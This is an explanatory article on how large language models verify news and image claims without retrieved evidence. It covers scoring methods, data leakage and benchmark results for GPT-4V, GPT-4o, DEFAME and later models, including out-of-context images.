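# Closed-book verification of news and disinformation claims by large language models

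## What closed-book verification is and how it is scored

In closed-book verification, a language model judges whether a claim is true using only what it learned in training, with no search and no supplied documents. The claim may be a sentence from a speech, a rumour on social media or a photograph with a caption. In open-book verification, the model receives evidence with the claim or retrieves it. *Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Real-World Fact-Checking* (Geng, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024) calls the closed-book condition "evidence-free", and *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) calls it "no-context".

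The argument for closed-book verification is that retrieval takes computing time and introduces errors, while large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already contain a great deal of information. Geng and colleagues hypothesised that a multimodal model (one that takes images, and sometimes video, as well as text) could verify claims without retrieved evidence.

### What a fact-check consists of

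Professional fact-checking follows a fairly settled routine, and checking a single claim can take hours or days. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, described the process at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. A writer researches the claim, using on-the-record interviews, and drafts an article with a recommended ruling. After the article is edited, a panel of at least three editors decides the ruling, and the site publishes it with a list of sources. The editors base the ruling on the information available when the person made the statement.

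Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, use a PolitiFact example to show the parts of a fact-check. The claim is Donald Trump's statement in the first presidential debate of 2020 that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. The evidence is the employment record, which showed a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counted from the start of the recovery. The verdict was False. The justification is the text explaining how the figures lead to the verdict, including why counting from the recovery makes the fairest comparison.

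Without the evidence, a system has only the claim to work from. Some early automated fact-checkers worked this way and could learn little beyond the wording of claims, and Guo and colleagues warn that such surface patterns fail to catch well-written misinformation. A large language model is better placed because its training text may well have included the employment figures, but its justification still suffers from the lack of evidence. The fact-checking profession's international code, as summarised on the page *International networks* by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, commits its signatories to letting readers verify the findings themselves. Even a fluent, correct closed-book explanation can give the reader nothing to follow up, because it comes from the same model as the verdict.

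### Knowledge from training

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model has no separate file of facts to look up, and what it produces has no date or source attached.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it is 31 August 2025. The cutoff is not a sharp boundary. Quelle and Bovet found no sudden fall in the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after their official cutoff in September 2021, and suspected that later training on human feedback had added newer facts. A fact-check published after the cutoff may also concern an earlier event. For *DEFAME*, a paper presenting an open-book fact-checking system of the same name, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) built a test entirely from claims dated after the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they note that some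 of these claims may still go back to earlier events.

Data leakage occurs when the training data contain the test claims or their published verdicts. Recall of leaked data is easy to mistake for ordinary knowledge. A model might answer False to Trump's claim about jobs because it learned employment figures that contradict the claim, or because it learned PolitiFact's ruling from the article. Quelle and Bovet concede that recalling a ruling might be good enough for old rumours that recur, but it is no reason to expect a correct verdict on a new rumour.

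The usual precaution is to test on claims newer than the model's training cutoff. This removes most leakage, but the model also lacks knowledge of the events themselves, so a drop in accuracy on new claims is not enough alone to determine how much of the earlier score came from leaked verdicts.

### Two ways of asking

With direct prompting the user asks for the verdict at once, without giving examples and without asking for prior reasoning. Studies often call this "zero-shot", which strictly means only that the prompt holds no worked examples. Here is a direct prompt for an invented claim about an invented town:

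> Claim: "This photograph shows Varnholm's main railway station under water on 3 May 2024." Is the claim supported, refuted or misleading, or is there not enough information? Reply with one of these four labels and nothing else.

With chain-of-thought prompting the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it gives the verdict:

> Claim: "This photograph shows Varnholm's main railway station under water on 3 May 2024." First write down, step by step, everything you know or can see in the photograph that bears on the claim. Then, on the last line, give one verdict: supported, refuted, misleading or not enough information.

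The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend only on the words before it, so reasoning can change the verdict only if it comes first. Some prompts in the literature look like chain-of-thought but ask for the reasoning after the verdict. Geng and colleagues, for example, asked for "step-by-step reasoning" in a field that came after the prediction, so their set-up is direct prompting with an added explanation. Braun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, in which one version of GPT-4o picked a label straight away and the other was instructed to reason first.

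Many newer models generate reasoning before they answer, regardless of the prompt, so asking for only a label does not guarantee a verdict without reasoning.

### Three kinds of misleading image

Braun and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of the claims examined by professional fact-checkers combine text with images or other media. The photograph of the flooded station could mislead in at least three ways.

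The picture of the flooded station could be a manipulated image, made by adding water to a real photograph of the dry station. It could be an AI-generated image, meaning software produced some or all of the picture. Or it could be an out-of-context image, a genuine photograph presented with a false account of what it shows, or where or when it was taken. For example, it might show a flooded station in another town eleven years earlier.

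*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fact-checked claims, scores each picture separately for authenticity and context. It also tags forgeries, meaning media that someone invented mostly or entirely by hand. Authenticity is hard to judge in boundary cases. A watermark or logo does not count as manipulation, because it does not change what the picture conveys. Unaltered footage of a staged scene counts as authentic, even when it is deceptively presented as spontaneous. Human annotators who rechecked a sample agreed with the benchmark's automated labels on authenticity in 73% of cases, compared with 98% for the truth of the accompanying text.

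Manipulated and AI-generated images may contain telltale flaws, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or garbled lettering, though good generators produce fewer of these. An out-of-context image has no such flaws because nobody altered it. Its caption misrepresents what it shows, and proving that requires knowing where the picture came from. A fact-checker would run a reverse image search, which finds web pages that carry the same picture, and look for a page published before the supposed event.

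A closed-book model can check a photograph's caption in two ways. It may find something in the image that contradicts the caption, such as a street sign in the wrong language, a landmark, or snow in a picture supposedly taken in July. It may also recognize the photograph, if the picture is well known enough to have appeared in the training data with its true story. If neither helps, a true caption and a false one can seem equally plausible.

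An experiment by Braun and colleagues gives some idea of how much origin matters. They removed the four tools in their open-book system one at a time. On VERITE, a test set built around out-of-context images, the full system told true from false claims with 83.9% accuracy. Without reverse image search, accuracy fell to 73.7%. Removing ordinary web search, keyword image search or a tool that estimates the country where a photograph was taken lowered accuracy by no more than about three points.

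### Labels, and where the claims come from

The simplest labels are true and false. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" when a system works from evidence, because such systems usually don't check whether the evidence is reliable, and their verdicts can be wrong if it isn't. These labels are a little odd for closed-book verification, where the model is given no documents, but studies that compare the two conditions use the same labels for both.

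Many test sets add two more labels. "Misleading" covers claims that are literally accurate but leave a false impression, typically by omitting context; some test sets also use it for claims with conflicting evidence. "Not enough information", or NEI, means that a claim can be neither supported nor refuted. Fact-checkers often use finer scales. PolitiFact has six ratings, from True to Pants on Fire, which it reserves for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous.

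In closed-book tests, NEI as the correct label means that professionals looked at the evidence and could not settle the claim, while a model's NEI answer often means only that its training does not settle it. NEI may be the most sensible answer a model can give to a true claim about last week's news, but ordinary scoring still marks it wrong.

Most real-world test claims come from fact-checkers' websites. ClaimReview, a short piece of code introduced in 2015, makes them easy to collect. Fact-checkers add it to an article so that software can recognise the article as a fact-check. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* lists three required items: a summary of the claim, a rating and the address of the full article. Its sample entry rates the claim "The world is flat" as 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the label "False". Google announced in 2025 that it would stop using ClaimReview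 to highlight fact-checks in its search results (Poynter, 2025), but the standard is open and organisations such as Full Fact still use it.

Rothermel and colleagues gathered about 398,000 such reviews from 2016 to March 2026. They kept only publishers that belong to one of two professional networks. One is the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). Under *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, it admits legally registered organisations that regularly publish non-partisan reports on the accuracy of public claims.

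Turning a review into a test item takes some judgement, because rating schemes differ between organisations and somebody has to decide how to classify ratings such as "half true" or "three Pinocchios". For their set of 300 claims, Braun and colleagues used a language model to map the obvious ratings. A researcher labelled the doubtful ones by hand, and a second annotator compared every item with the original article. The team also rewrote claims that gave the answer away, since the text in the markup sometimes includes a phrase such as "falsely claims".

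Fact-checkers' reviews are also heavily skewed, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of reviews concerned a claim that was true, in context and not misleading. A model could therefore score well on a test made of raw reviews by rejecting every claim. To prevent this, they had language models rewrite false claims into correct ones until true and false claims were balanced. Invented true claims might have a recognisable style, so they tested two models on original and rewritten true claims and found that the models did not do consistently better on the rewritten ones. VERITE also creates part of its material, by swapping images or altering captions.

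### Accuracy, baselines and calibration

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the model's label matches the correct one. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common verdict. Of the 300 claims in Braun and colleagues, 129 are refuted, 89 supported, 61 misleading and 21 NEI, so always answering "refuted" would score 43%. On a balanced true/false test, the baseline is 50%. An accuracy of 48% would therefore be only slightly above the baseline on the four-label test and below it on the two-label one.

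Macro-F1 penalizes this trick. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all labels, so the 21 NEI claims count as much as the 129 refuted ones. A model that always answers "refuted" has a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.60. Its F1 on each of the other three labels is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.15.

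Neither measure accounts for how confident the model was. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Geng and colleagues asked for a confidence percentage with every verdict to check this. Good calibration doesn't prove that a model knows the answers. A model that guesses at random on a balanced true/false test, and states 50% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated even though its verdicts are useless.

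### Squared error and the price of a wrong verdict

Rothermel and colleagues use squared error as their main measure, which takes the model's confidence into account. The model rates each claim on a scale from −1 (false) to +1 (true), with 0 for "don't know". The error on a claim is the square of the distance between the model's rating and the correct value, and the model's score is the mean error over all claims, so lower is better. If the claim is true, a rating of +1 scores 0, a rating of 0 scores 1, and a rating of −1, a flipped verdict, is off by 2 and scores 4.

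Suppose two models rate 100 claims, each either plainly true or plainly false. Model A answers every claim with full confidence and gets 81 right and 19 wrong, so its mean squared error is 19 × 4 / 100 = 0.76. Model B gets 62 right with full confidence and answers 0 on the other 38, so its error is 38 × 1 / 100 = 0.38.

| | Right | Flipped | "Don't know" | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
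| Model A | 81 | 19 | 0 | 81% | 0.76 |
| Model B | 62 | 0 | 38 | 62% | 0.38 |

A has much higher accuracy than B, but B has half the squared error. Geng and colleagues report accuracy both over all claims and over only those the model called true or false. Counted the second way, A's accuracy stays at 81% and B's rises to 100%, so accuracy also favors B.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. B is safer for someone who will repeat its answers without checking them, because it never calls a true claim false. A is more useful to an editor who needs a first guess on every item and will check them all.

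The penalty of 4 also determines when a model should commit to a verdict. If its preferred verdict has a probability *q* of being right, answering with full confidence gives an expected error of 4(1 − *q*), while "don't know" always gives an error of 1. Full confidence is therefore better than "don't know" only when *q* is above 75%. The expected error is lowest when the answer is 2*q* − 1 from zero, in the direction of the preferred verdict. If Model A's confidence could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy would be to answer 0.62 or −0.62 every time, since its *q* is 0.81. This would reduce its error from 0.76 to about 0.62 without changing any verdicts.

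Accuracy on such a scale needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can lower the score of a model whose answers stay near 0. Rothermel and colleagues treat an answer as NEI unless it lies more than a third of the way from 0 to either end. If a model's answers to all 100 claims were on the correct side of 0, but only 0.3 away from it, its accuracy would be zero. Its squared error would be 0.49, well below Model A's.

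## GPT-4V and later models on claims with images

In March 2024, Geng and colleagues published an early systematic test of closed-book verification on claims with pictures. They compared GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, with three open models, MiniGPT-v2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. Newer models have superseded all four, but the study still matters because the team examined the models' explanations as well as their labels, and because later researchers reused its prompt.

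The claims came from four sets. The team drew 400 from Fauxtography, which contains claims about photographs that the fact-checking site Snopes and the news agency Reuters had examined. COSMOS, a set designed for detecting out-of-context images, supplied 480 captioned pictures from Snopes and news outlets. MOCHEG consists mainly of text claims from Snopes and PolitiFact, with pictures attached as evidence. The team kept only the 504 items in which the claim was about the picture, and removed pictures with words such as "fake" printed across them. The fourth set, Post-4V, was the team's own collection of 186 claims from Snopes articles published after GPT-4V's release on 26 September 2023.

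The team asked "Is it true that" followed by the claim, and requested a True or False prediction, then an explanation and a confidence percentage. They later repeated the test with the reasoning first, but the main results below come from the original order. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, with and without the image.

| | Fauxtography | COSMOS | MOCHEG | Post-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
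| GPT-4V | 82.1 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| LLaVA-13B | 52.3 | 67.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 46.3 | 50.0 | 44.8 | 37.1 |
| Majority baseline | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4V, no picture | 71.0 | 57.5 | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| LLaVA-13B, no picture | 62.0 | 75.8 | 61.5 | 60.8 |

Overall accuracy counts a reply as correct if it contains the correct label, even if the explanation adds that the model cannot verify the claim. GPT-4V's overall accuracy was at least 30 points above the majority baseline on the three older sets and 17 points above it on Post-4V. LLaVA-13B beat the baseline by a wide margin only on COSMOS. LLaVA-7B answered True to almost everything, including 337 of the 400 Fauxtography claims, half of which were false.

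GPT-4V's lower score on Post-4V could mean that leaked verdicts had helped it on the older sets. Some of its explanations suggest leakage. It described a picture of Hillary Clinton shaking hands with Osama bin Laden as "a known piece of misinformation", and on the three older sets, but not on Post-4V, it often wrote that someone had already checked or debunked the claim. Still, GPT-4V was right 86.5% of the time when it mentioned an earlier fact-check and an average of 84.4% when it did not, so openly recalled rulings account for little of its score. This comparison would miss cases where the model used a remembered ruling without mentioning it. With only 186 claims in Post-4V, chance alone could also move the score by about six points either way.

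### Taking the picture away

Geng and colleagues then gave the models the same claims as text only. GPT-4V did worse on all four sets, but for different reasons. On Fauxtography, many more of its replies left out a required field. Its accuracy on the claims it plainly labelled true or false fell only from 81.9% to 80.1%, so the wording of these old rumours was usually enough to judge them. On COSMOS, accuracy on such claims fell from 86.2% to 64.0%, and GPT-4V leaned heavily towards False. One true claim was that a photograph showed a Red Cross burial worker demonstrating how to put on protective gloves. GPT-4V accepted the claim when it had the picture, and described the protective clothing and the watching crowd. When it had only the text, it answered False with 50% confidence because it could not confirm the details.

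LLaVA-13B, by contrast, did better on all four sets without the images. Geng and colleagues attribute this to manipulated pictures that had misled it. One was a doctored photograph of Barack Obama holding a T-shirt with the slogan "Michelle Obama 2020". When given the picture, the model described the shirt and concluded that the claim was true, but when given only the text, it rejected the claim and added that Obama was unlikely to endorse a campaign by his wife. The same happened with a doctored picture of Joe Biden, an elderly woman and a gun.

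Manipulation cannot be the whole explanation, because COSMOS is about out-of-context images rather than altered ones, and LLaVA-13B also gained eight points there when the picture was removed. Its answers suggest that it generally treats any picture that fits the caption as proof of the caption. On Fauxtography, it called 286 claims true with the pictures and 167 without them. Removing the picture helped about as much as the best remedy the team found, putting one or two worked examples in the prompt. On COSMOS, two examples raised LLaVA-13B's accuracy to 76.5%, compared with 75.8% with no picture.

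That last figure also casts some doubt on COSMOS as a test of images, because a small model that saw only the captions came within about four points of GPT-4V with the pictures. Similarly, text alone was often enough to classify the items in *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark of out-of-context images, largely because of how the benchmark was constructed. COSMOS mixes material from Snopes and news outlets, so its true and false captions may differ in style.

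Adding a picture can also change newer models' answers, though not always in the direction it changed LLaVA's. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports a test of thirteen models on a different task, deciding whether a phrase in a sentence is figurative or literal. The models were told to decide from the sentence alone, but a picture of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels and a picture of the wrong reading changed 19.4%. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of those labels moved towards the reading shown. Agreement with human annotators was the same with either picture or none. If fact-checking models behave similarly, a change of verdict after adding a photograph is weak evidence that the model learned anything from it.

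### Six kinds of error

Geng and colleagues identified six types of failure from GPT-4V's explanations and give one example of each. They do not report how often each type occurs.

Four of the six examples are true claims that GPT-4V rejected. The first is a photograph of an octopus with 96 tentacles. GPT-4V replied, with 90% confidence, that octopuses typically have eight and that the picture might be manipulated. The team classes this error as a lack of knowledge, specifically of an obscure, counterintuitive fact. The same reasoning would have given the right answer for most pictures of impossible-looking animals.

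In another example, a photograph of the fire at Notre-Dame shows the Eiffel Tower directly behind the cathedral. GPT-4V correctly noted that the two landmarks are not close together, but it did not consider that a telephoto lens makes distant objects look close to those in front, and it concluded with 95% confidence that the claim was false. The team classifies this as distortion from perspective and lens.

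A third picture shows a pin placed in the collar of a Chinese officer's uniform to correct posture during training. GPT-4V interpreted the scene as someone adjusting the decorations on a uniform and answered False, again with 95% confidence. The team attributes the mistake to a blurry or incomplete image that made the pin's purpose hard to see.

The fourth rejected claim, that Playboy had published certain photographs of the actress Brooke Shields, was ambiguous. Playboy Press had published them, but Playboy magazine had not. GPT-4V included both facts in its explanation but took "Playboy" to mean the magazine and answered False with 90% confidence. The error came from reading the claim in only one way, so more knowledge would not have helped.

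The example for "similar images" is a claim that a photograph shows a group of underappreciated Vietnam veterans. The men are actors in the comedy *Tropic Thunder*. GPT-4V recognised that they were actors but identified the film as *Platoon*, with 95% confidence. It correctly rejected the claim, so scoring only the label would miss the error in its explanation.

The remaining type is incomplete verification, where the model checks only part of a claim. In the example, a magnetic resonance image is said to capture a mother's kiss releasing a burst of oxytocin in her baby's brain. GPT-4V accepted the claim with 75% confidence, although such a scan cannot capture chemical reactions. However, the label printed beside the example is also True, so either the label is a mistake or the team is objecting only to the reasoning.

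In five of the six cases, GPT-4V stated 90% or 95% confidence. Over the whole test, its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, whereas LLaVA-13B was overconfident. These findings are compatible, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. But GPT-4V stated confidence above 80% for most of its answers, so its confidence scores were of limited use for identifying which answers needed checking.

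### Opposite leanings on recent posts

*XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, August 2025) tested later models on more recent material. Its dataset has 2,400 posts with pictures from the social network X, dated January 2024 to April 2025, after the October 2023 knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 1,200 real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. The 1,200 fake ones were flagged by BBC-certified journalists or by users of Community Notes, X's own fact-checking scheme. The team matched the two groups by topic and by the general look of their pictures.

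They first gave three models a subset of 120 real and 120 fake posts, without evidence, and asked for a verdict and reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Real posts | Fake posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.3 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 76.7 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

GPT-4o and Google's Gemini had almost the same overall accuracy but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4o tended to call a post fake when it could not confirm it, and did so with about half of the real posts. Gemini and Qwen, a small open model from China, tended to accept a post unless the picture and caption clearly clashed. Qwen accepted more than half of the fake posts.

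GPT-4o caught 89.7% of deepfakes (generated or digitally altered pictures), 93.8% of out-of-context images and 91.1% of posts with misleading text. These rates don't show that it recognised what was wrong with the posts, because a model that calls half of all real posts fake will catch many fakes without doing so. Its average confidence was 87.4% on deepfakes and 77% on out-of-context images, even though it labelled a higher share of the out-of-context images correctly. The groups are also small, with the percentages corresponding to about 26 of 29 deepfakes and 45 of 48 out-of-context images.

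Xiao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without evidence on samples from older datasets. Its accuracy was 91.9% on the Snopes and Reuters collection from which Geng and colleagues took their Fauxtography sample, compared with 70.5% on XFacta. Xiao and colleagues attribute the high score to memorisation. Accuracy on fake items was about 90% on both sets, but accuracy on real items was 93.5% on the older set and 51.0% on XFacta. Leaked verdicts or ordinary knowledge of older events could explain this difference.

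A strong lean towards calling posts misinformation can even improve a model's headline score. In *MERIT*, Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025) built an open-book system that passes the results of three checks to a final judge. When they removed the checks, the judge labelled 97.3% of authentic posts as misinformation. This version still had the highest F1 for detecting misinformation of any they tried, 82.7%, because about 70% of the test items were misinformation. The judge's rules allowed it to call a post authentic only if all three checks had passed, so much of the lean was due to the set-up. Even so, the example shows why accuracy on real and fake posts needs to be reported separately.

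### Claims that combine several facts

The claims in these tests usually depend on one picture, but *Piecing It All Together* (Wang, Rangapur et al., 2024) covers claims that require several pieces of information. Its dataset, MMCV, contains 15,569 text claims, with passages, tables and images as evidence. The number of "hops" is how many pieces of evidence a claim needs, from one to four. The team tested the models closed-book and then with the correct ("gold") evidence supplied. The table shows macro-F1 in percent, with the closed-book score first.

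| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8 / 71.8 | 60.7 / 60.5 | 56.2 / 56.1 | 61.2 / 61.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.2 / 79.2 | 61.7 / 71.7 | 58.4 / 65.9 | 58.7 / 67.0 |
| LLaVA-7B | 63.6 / 57.2 | 63.9 / 61.5 | 66.8 / 63.8 | 64.6 / 66.4 |

For GPT-4o and Gemini, closed-book performance fell by more than ten points from one-hop to three-hop claims. This would be expected if a model has to know every fact in a chain to reach the right verdict. LLaVA's scores did not fall, and this much smaller model had the best average closed-book performance. Its lead is poor evidence that it knew more, because the team read 100 of its outputs and found frequent invented details even where the label was correct, especially on claims with more hops.

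The way the team made false claims may also have raised the closed-book scores. They had a language model alter true claims by substituting words, swapping entities or changing dates. Their examples include a claim about the Colosseum in Paris and one that dates the Eiffel Tower to 2050. A model can reject such claims using common knowledge or simple logic, without knowing the specific facts in the evidence.

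GPT-4o's scores barely changed when it received the evidence. It probably made little use of the evidence under this prompt, since its scores were too low to suggest that it already knew the relevant facts. Wang, Rangapur and colleagues had taken the prompt, which puts the prediction first, from the GPT-4V study. In a separate test on 100 claims per hop, with the evidence and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored between 71% and 83%. Four human experts who received the evidence scored between 78% and 91% on a similar sample. The gap between closed-book and gold-evidence scores thus depends on both what a model knows and how well it uses evidence.

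The models' reported confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy on the harder claims. They reported at least 90% confidence for most answers. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy on one- and two-hop claims, but with lower accuracy on many of the three- and four-hop claims.

### Recent models with no search

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested eleven models released between late 2025 and August 2026. Each received a picture with a general instruction to verify it, and had to answer "supported" or "refuted" without any tools. Unlike the benchmark of Rothermel and colleagues, this test gives the model no claim to check, so the model must work out what the picture conveys and whether that is factual. Recognizing that a picture is AI-generated is not enough to answer correctly, because a generated picture may depict a documented event accurately.

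The 1,527 test pictures include real and synthetic images from the web and images the team generated. Some of the generated images show a documented situation with one detail changed. For one item about a museum, the verdict depends on distinguishing the museum's opening from an earlier stage of construction.

Since 1,150 of the pictures were refuted and 377 supported, the team used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Guessing gives 50% on this measure. The table shows five of the eleven models. Its last column gives the share of pictures for which the model reached the correct verdict and gave sufficient grounds for it.

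| | Supported pictures | Refuted pictures | Balanced accuracy | Correct with sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.6 | 72.2 | 75.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.6 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.7 | 96.5 | 62.6 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 95.5 | 24.4 | 60.0 | 3.0 |

Some of these models still lean towards one verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro refuted nearly everything, and GLM-4.6V, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, accepted nearly everything. Models from the same company can lean in different directions. On XFacta, GPT-4o leaned towards "fake" and Gemini 2.0 Flash towards "real", while here GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate on supported pictures than on refuted ones. The leaning seems to vary with the version and the task, so a user would have to measure it for each.

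GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on about three quarters of the pictures but rarely stated the fact that would justify it. With search and image tools, its balanced accuracy rose only about two points, to 78.1%, while its share of correct and well-grounded answers rose to 50.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the grounds by comparing each answer with private reference material. It was also one of the models tested, but the gap is far too large for favouritism to explain.

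Wang, Liu and colleagues give separate results for web and generated pictures only for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Without tools, it scored 74.5% on web pictures and 61.1% on generated ones. The web pictures include images from fact-checking sites, some of which may have been in its training data, whereas the generated pictures were new. But the generated errors may simply have been subtler.

### Why out-of-context images are hardest

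A picture that fits its caption proves little, as GPT-4V's answer to one claim from Geng and colleagues shows. The claim was that a photograph showed the Robertson Draw Fire burning outside Red Lodge, Montana, in June 2021. GPT-4V answered True with 90% confidence. Its explanation was that the picture showed a mountainside on fire above a small town, and that the press had reported such a fire near Red Lodge. Both points are relevant, but the same reasoning would apply equally to a photograph of a fire above any other small mountain town.

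Some benchmarks make this task easier than it is in practice. *MFC-Bench* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes out-of-context pairs made from real pictures and real captions, and tests whether models can tell if the claim matches its image. In one pair, a caption about a girl with a sign supporting Donald Trump was paired with a picture of a Muslim protest. A model can spot that mismatch by looking, but not one where a photograph shows a flood in the wrong town and everything visible fits the caption. Even so, GPT-4o's F1 was only 69.4% over the whole benchmark, which also includes manipulated images and other tasks.

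Searching the web for facts about a headline does not reliably reveal whether the picture belongs with it. The full system of Shopnil and colleagues detected 92.0% of the items with manipulated or generated pictures and 84.3% of those with false text, but only 69.7% of those whose picture and text did not belong together. It could search for facts about the headline but could not look up where the picture came from.

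If a model cannot tell where a picture was taken, it should say so. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. It uses "out-of-context" to describe questions that a picture cannot settle, rather than pictures with false captions. One group of questions asks about the identity, place, time or event behind a picture. The score averages how often a model correctly declined to answer and how sound its reasons were. On yes/no questions in this group, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 30.8% and GPT-4o 53.8%. Google's open model Gemma 4 26B scored higher, at 76.3%, so the weakness does not necessarily disappear in larger or more capable models.

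Text search can make verdicts on out-of-context images worse. When Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o web pages found by searching for the text of each post, its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 97.5% on real posts but fell from 93.8% to 77.1% on out-of-context images. The pages confirmed that the event in the text had happened, and GPT-4o treated this as support for the whole post. When the team instead searched for the picture and supplied text from the pages that carried it, accuracy on out-of-context images was 83.3%. This was still below the score without evidence, but GPT-4o was less biased towards labelling posts fake, and its accuracy on real posts was 70.0%.

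The same pattern appeared when Braun and colleagues removed reverse image search from their DEFAME system. Its accuracy on VERITE, where about two thirds of the pairs are false, fell ten points to 73.7%, while GPT-4o alone, with no tools, scored 78.7%. DEFAME could still search for text and for other pictures, but when it could not trace the picture in the claim, it was less accurate than the closed-book model inside it. On MOCHEG, which Braun and colleagues used as a set of text claims, removing the same tool lowered the score by only one point. Their analysis of DEFAME's mistakes suggests how the other tools could reduce accuracy. The system sometimes declared a claim supported as soon as it found any picture that matched the text, even if it was not the picture in the claim.

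## GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning

Geng and colleagues took their main GPT-4V results from a prompt that asked for the verdict before the reasoning. Braun and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a direct prompt and with one that asked for reasoning first, then gave the same model search tools through their DEFAME system. Their results therefore show how much reasoning and evidence each add.

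The closed-book reasoning was short, so the results may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. On VERITE, replies averaged 177 tokens (words or pieces of words) with chain-of-thought and 67 with the direct prompt.

In DEFAME, GPT-4o plans its own searches, summarises the results, reasons about the evidence and chooses a label. If the label is NEI (not enough information), the system searches again, for up to three rounds in total. It excludes the major fact-checking sites and, if the claim has a known date, any page published after that date, so it cannot simply look up the ruling. Checking a VERITE claim this way took about four minutes and cost 13 cents. GPT-4o alone took six seconds, or nine with step-by-step reasoning, and cost less than a cent.

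### Three older test sets and a newer one

The AVeriTeC test has 500 text claims taken from real fact-checks, of which 305 are refuted, 122 supported and 35 NEI. The other 38 have conflicting evidence or are technically true but leave out context. For AVeriTeC, DEFAME searched a fixed collection of documents instead of the web. The MOCHEG test has 1,689 text claims, of which 667 are refuted, 522 NEI and 500 supported. VERITE has 1,001 pairs of pictures and captions. The caption is true in 338 pairs, accompanies an unrelated picture in 325, and misdescribes the picture in 338.

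The newest claims in these three sets date from December 2021 (AVeriTeC), May 2022 (MOCHEG) and January 2023 (VERITE). All three dates are before GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff, and Braun and colleagues consider it highly likely that the model was trained on many of the claims and their verdicts.

They built ClaimReview2024+ to avoid this leakage. It contains 300 English claims, 160 as text only and 140 with a picture, from fact-checks published between 1 November 2023 and 18 January 2025. They found the claims by searching Google's database of fact-checks for keywords on ten broad topics, such as politics, health and climate.

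A recent fact-check can concern an old claim. One of the sample claims in Braun and colleagues' paper is about a picture said to show Syria's deposed president, Bashar al-Assad, in Moscow with the American commentator Tucker Carlson in December 2024. Another is that the United States staged the Moon landing, which users of the Chinese network Weibo were repeating in June 2024. GPT-4o could not have known about the first from its training, but it needs no recent knowledge to reject the second. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) questions whether tests built from recent fact-checks are free of contamination, which it warns can distort rankings.

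The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Each majority baseline is the share of claims with the dataset's most common label, such as 305 of 500 on AVeriTeC.

| | AVeriTeC | MOCHEG | VERITE | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 62.1 ± 0.4 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 78.7 ± 0.8 | 35.2 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 61.0 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 0.6 | 31.4 ± 4.5 |
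| DEFAME | 70.5 ± 0.6 | 59.2 ± 0.4 | 83.9 ± 0.5 | 69.7 ± 2.5 |
| Majority baseline | 61.0 | 39.5 | 66.2 | 43.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's average score on three sets and raised it on VERITE. The clearest difference is the four-point drop on MOCHEG, which is large compared with the spread across repeated runs and is based on many claims. On ClaimReview2024+, the 3.8-point gap is smaller than the spread of the chain-of-thought runs. The February 2025 version of the paper, which gives a single score for each method, has chain-of-thought slightly ahead on this set, by 36.6% to 34.7%. The spread also covers only repeated runs on the same claims. Drawing a different 300 claims would add nearly three points of uncertainty to each score.

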